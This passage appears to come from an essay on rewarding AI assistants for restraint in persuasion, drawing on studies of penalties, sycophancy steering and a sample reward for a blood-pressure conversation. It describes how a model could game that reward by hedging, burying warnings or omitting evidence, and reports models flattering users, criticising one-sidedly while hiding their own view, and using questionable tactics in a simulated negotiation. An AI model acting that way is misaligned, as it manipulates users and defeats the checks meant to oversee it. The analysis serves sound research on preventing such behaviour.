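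The assistant's wording also has to match its confidence. DeVilling suggests that it speak plainly above 90% confidence, qualify its statements between 60% and 80%, and state its doubt first below 60%. A developer could reward this directly, but the reward would affect only how sure the assistant sounds, so an assistant that is well calibrated about strokes could still bring them up every day.

The evidence for limiting length is mixed. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the length and speed of its replies, but halving the length of conversations about conspiracy theories made no detectable difference. A developer could limit only unrequested argument, for example to two sentences, and let the user ask for as much as they want.

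### Training against pressure

Wei and colleagues ran the closest published test of training against pressure. They kept the reward for persuasion but subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy the prosecutor used. After 200 training steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer such strategies. The reductions rose to 72% and 61% when the models had first learned from clean examples. The penalties worked better against coercion, such as threats and demands to believe, than against distortion. They also made the models less persuasive than models trained without penalties, though that might not be a loss for an ordinary assistant.

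Distortion may be harder to spot than pressure, which is usually visible in the reply. To notice a misrepresentation, the judge has to compare the reply with the evidence. The results also may not carry over to people, because an AI played both the juror and the judge. The penalties covered bad methods of persuasion but not persuasion that nobody had asked for, so an honest, polite assistant that brought up the tablets every day would not have been penalized.

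Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied something closer to unasked persuasion, though they changed the models' internal activity as the models answered instead of retraining them. They first made models choose a side on contested questions, then asked for advice as a user who leaned one way or the other. In three models whose internals they could access, they found a pattern of activity that separated agreement with the user from disagreement. When they pushed against this pattern, two of the three models reversed their advice.

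When the researchers did this only in conversations where the model disagreed, its replies moved towards whatever the user already thought. That might be what the user wants on a question with no right answer. But for the blood-pressure user, it would replace a warning with flattery, because it would remove the disagreement as well as the pressure.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction with a similar limit. It selects the model closest to the normally trained one, among those that agree with users no more than the model did before that training. A developer could cap the rate of arguments users did not ask for in the same way, but this would preserve the earlier model's habits, good or bad.

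*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training models on what they must not do works better than training them on which answers people prefer. This method suits the parts of restraint that can be stated as clear prohibitions, such as "don't return to a closed subject." But restraint also includes a duty to speak, and an assistant trained only on prohibitions could satisfy them all by saying nothing.

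### A possible reward

A reward for restraint therefore has to pay for speaking as well as for stopping. For the test conversation described earlier, in which the blood-pressure user closes the subject and keeps asking for menus, the reward could have three parts:

- Two points multiplied by the share of the assistant's factual claims that are correct.
- Two points if the assistant states its disagreement once, with the main reason.
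- Minus one point each time it returns to the subject unasked after the user has closed it.

| What the assistant does | Accuracy | Disagreement | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns once, then writes the menus | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Warns, then returns three times | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Writes the menus and says nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Praises the supplement; half its claims are false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

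The reward doesn't depend on whether the user changes their mind, so the assistant gains nothing by wearing them down. Silence scores higher than nagging, which is debatable when the danger is a stroke. Halving the penalty would reverse that order, giving nagging 2.5 points and silence 2.

A model could also earn all four points in ways the developer didn't intend. It could hedge by saying, "Some people find that tablets suit them better than supplements, so you could mention it to your doctor." An inattentive judge might count this as disagreement, but the user could easily miss it. Or the model could bury a clear warning between the shopping list and the advice on freezing soup.

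The third way is to steer by omission. Suppose the user later asks what studies say about the supplement, and the assistant describes only the trials in which it failed. Every claim is true and the user asked for them, so the assistant is not penalized for leaving out the products that slightly lowered blood pressure. Current models already show similar one-sidedness. Pradhan and colleagues found that models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's own side, compared with 16% when the two agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention that it had a view of its own.

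A developer could catch hedged and buried warnings by showing the assistant's reply to a separate model and asking it what the assistant thinks of the plan, and why. If that model can't tell, the assistant gets no credit for disagreeing. People skim more than models do, so the developer should sometimes run the same test with people too.

The developer could catch omissions by listing the important facts on both sides beforehand and rewarding the assistant for covering them. The list has to be short, because rewarding every relevant fact would encourage the assistant to include too many. Rewarding the number of correct claims, rather than the share of claims that are correct, would have the same result. The developer could also ask the same question as two users with opposite views. The assistant is choosing facts for their effect if, for example, it mentions the small benefit of some supplements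 only to people who already distrust supplements.

The training also needs cases in which the user is right. Otherwise the model could earn its two points by disagreeing with everybody. If it lost six points for objecting to a correct belief, disagreeing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% sure that the user was wrong. A smaller penalty would lead it to disagree when it was less sure, which might suit warnings about medicines. Someone has to decide which users are right, and if the developer's answers are wrong, the reward will train the model to correct people who know better. The first training cases should therefore be ones that experts consider settled.

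The penalty for returning also needs an exception for new symptoms, or the assistant would lose a point for a justified warning.

### Who sets the reward

Suppose the developer also adds one point for each star in the user's rating. The assistant that praised the supplement gets five stars, for a total of six points, and the restrained one gets three stars, for a total of seven. If each star counts double, the flattering assistant wins by 11 points to 10. Users would not see the change in weight, though they might find the assistant more pleasant.

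Companies have a reason to increase that weight, because satisfied users come back. OpenAI has committed to optimising its models' responses to benefit the user, rather than to increase revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That is the right commitment, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because its published rules describe the behaviour it wants and not its full training process.

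Companies also have reasons to train models to persuade. Barnes pointed out that businesses spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, a small part of which would pay for major research. Chang and colleagues mention training assistants to point out shopping opportunities. Wei and colleagues argue that developers now train models for tasks that require persuasion, such as negotiating or running a company. They cite a simulated business in which Claude Opus 5 used questionable tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. If the same model also answers patients' questions, its developer has to check that it doesn't use similar tactics on them.

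Competition also gives companies some reason for restraint, since an assistant that argues too much can lose users, as the stealth experiment suggested. But that pressure works against unwelcome arguments and does little to discourage flattery, which users usually welcome.

Governments may want AI to persuade more on some subjects and say less on others. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes notes that two Chinese chatbots went offline for modification in 2017 after criticising the Communist Party. The essay also imagines a well-meant version, in which public anger about fake news leads companies to optimise corrections for how well they change minds. Officially recognised experts would then decide what the system persuades people to believe. The law can also require restraint. Chang and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits some systems that have a manipulative effect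 even if nobody intended it.

Developers' choices already differ widely. On public policy, Pradhan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user's view, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. They attribute the differences to training, though they can't tell which ones the companies intended. Across all subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its own view in 42% of the replies that criticised the user's position, while Muse Glimmer 30B never did. Outsiders can measure such differences without seeing the rewards used in training, by posing as users with opposite views and asking a model the same question.
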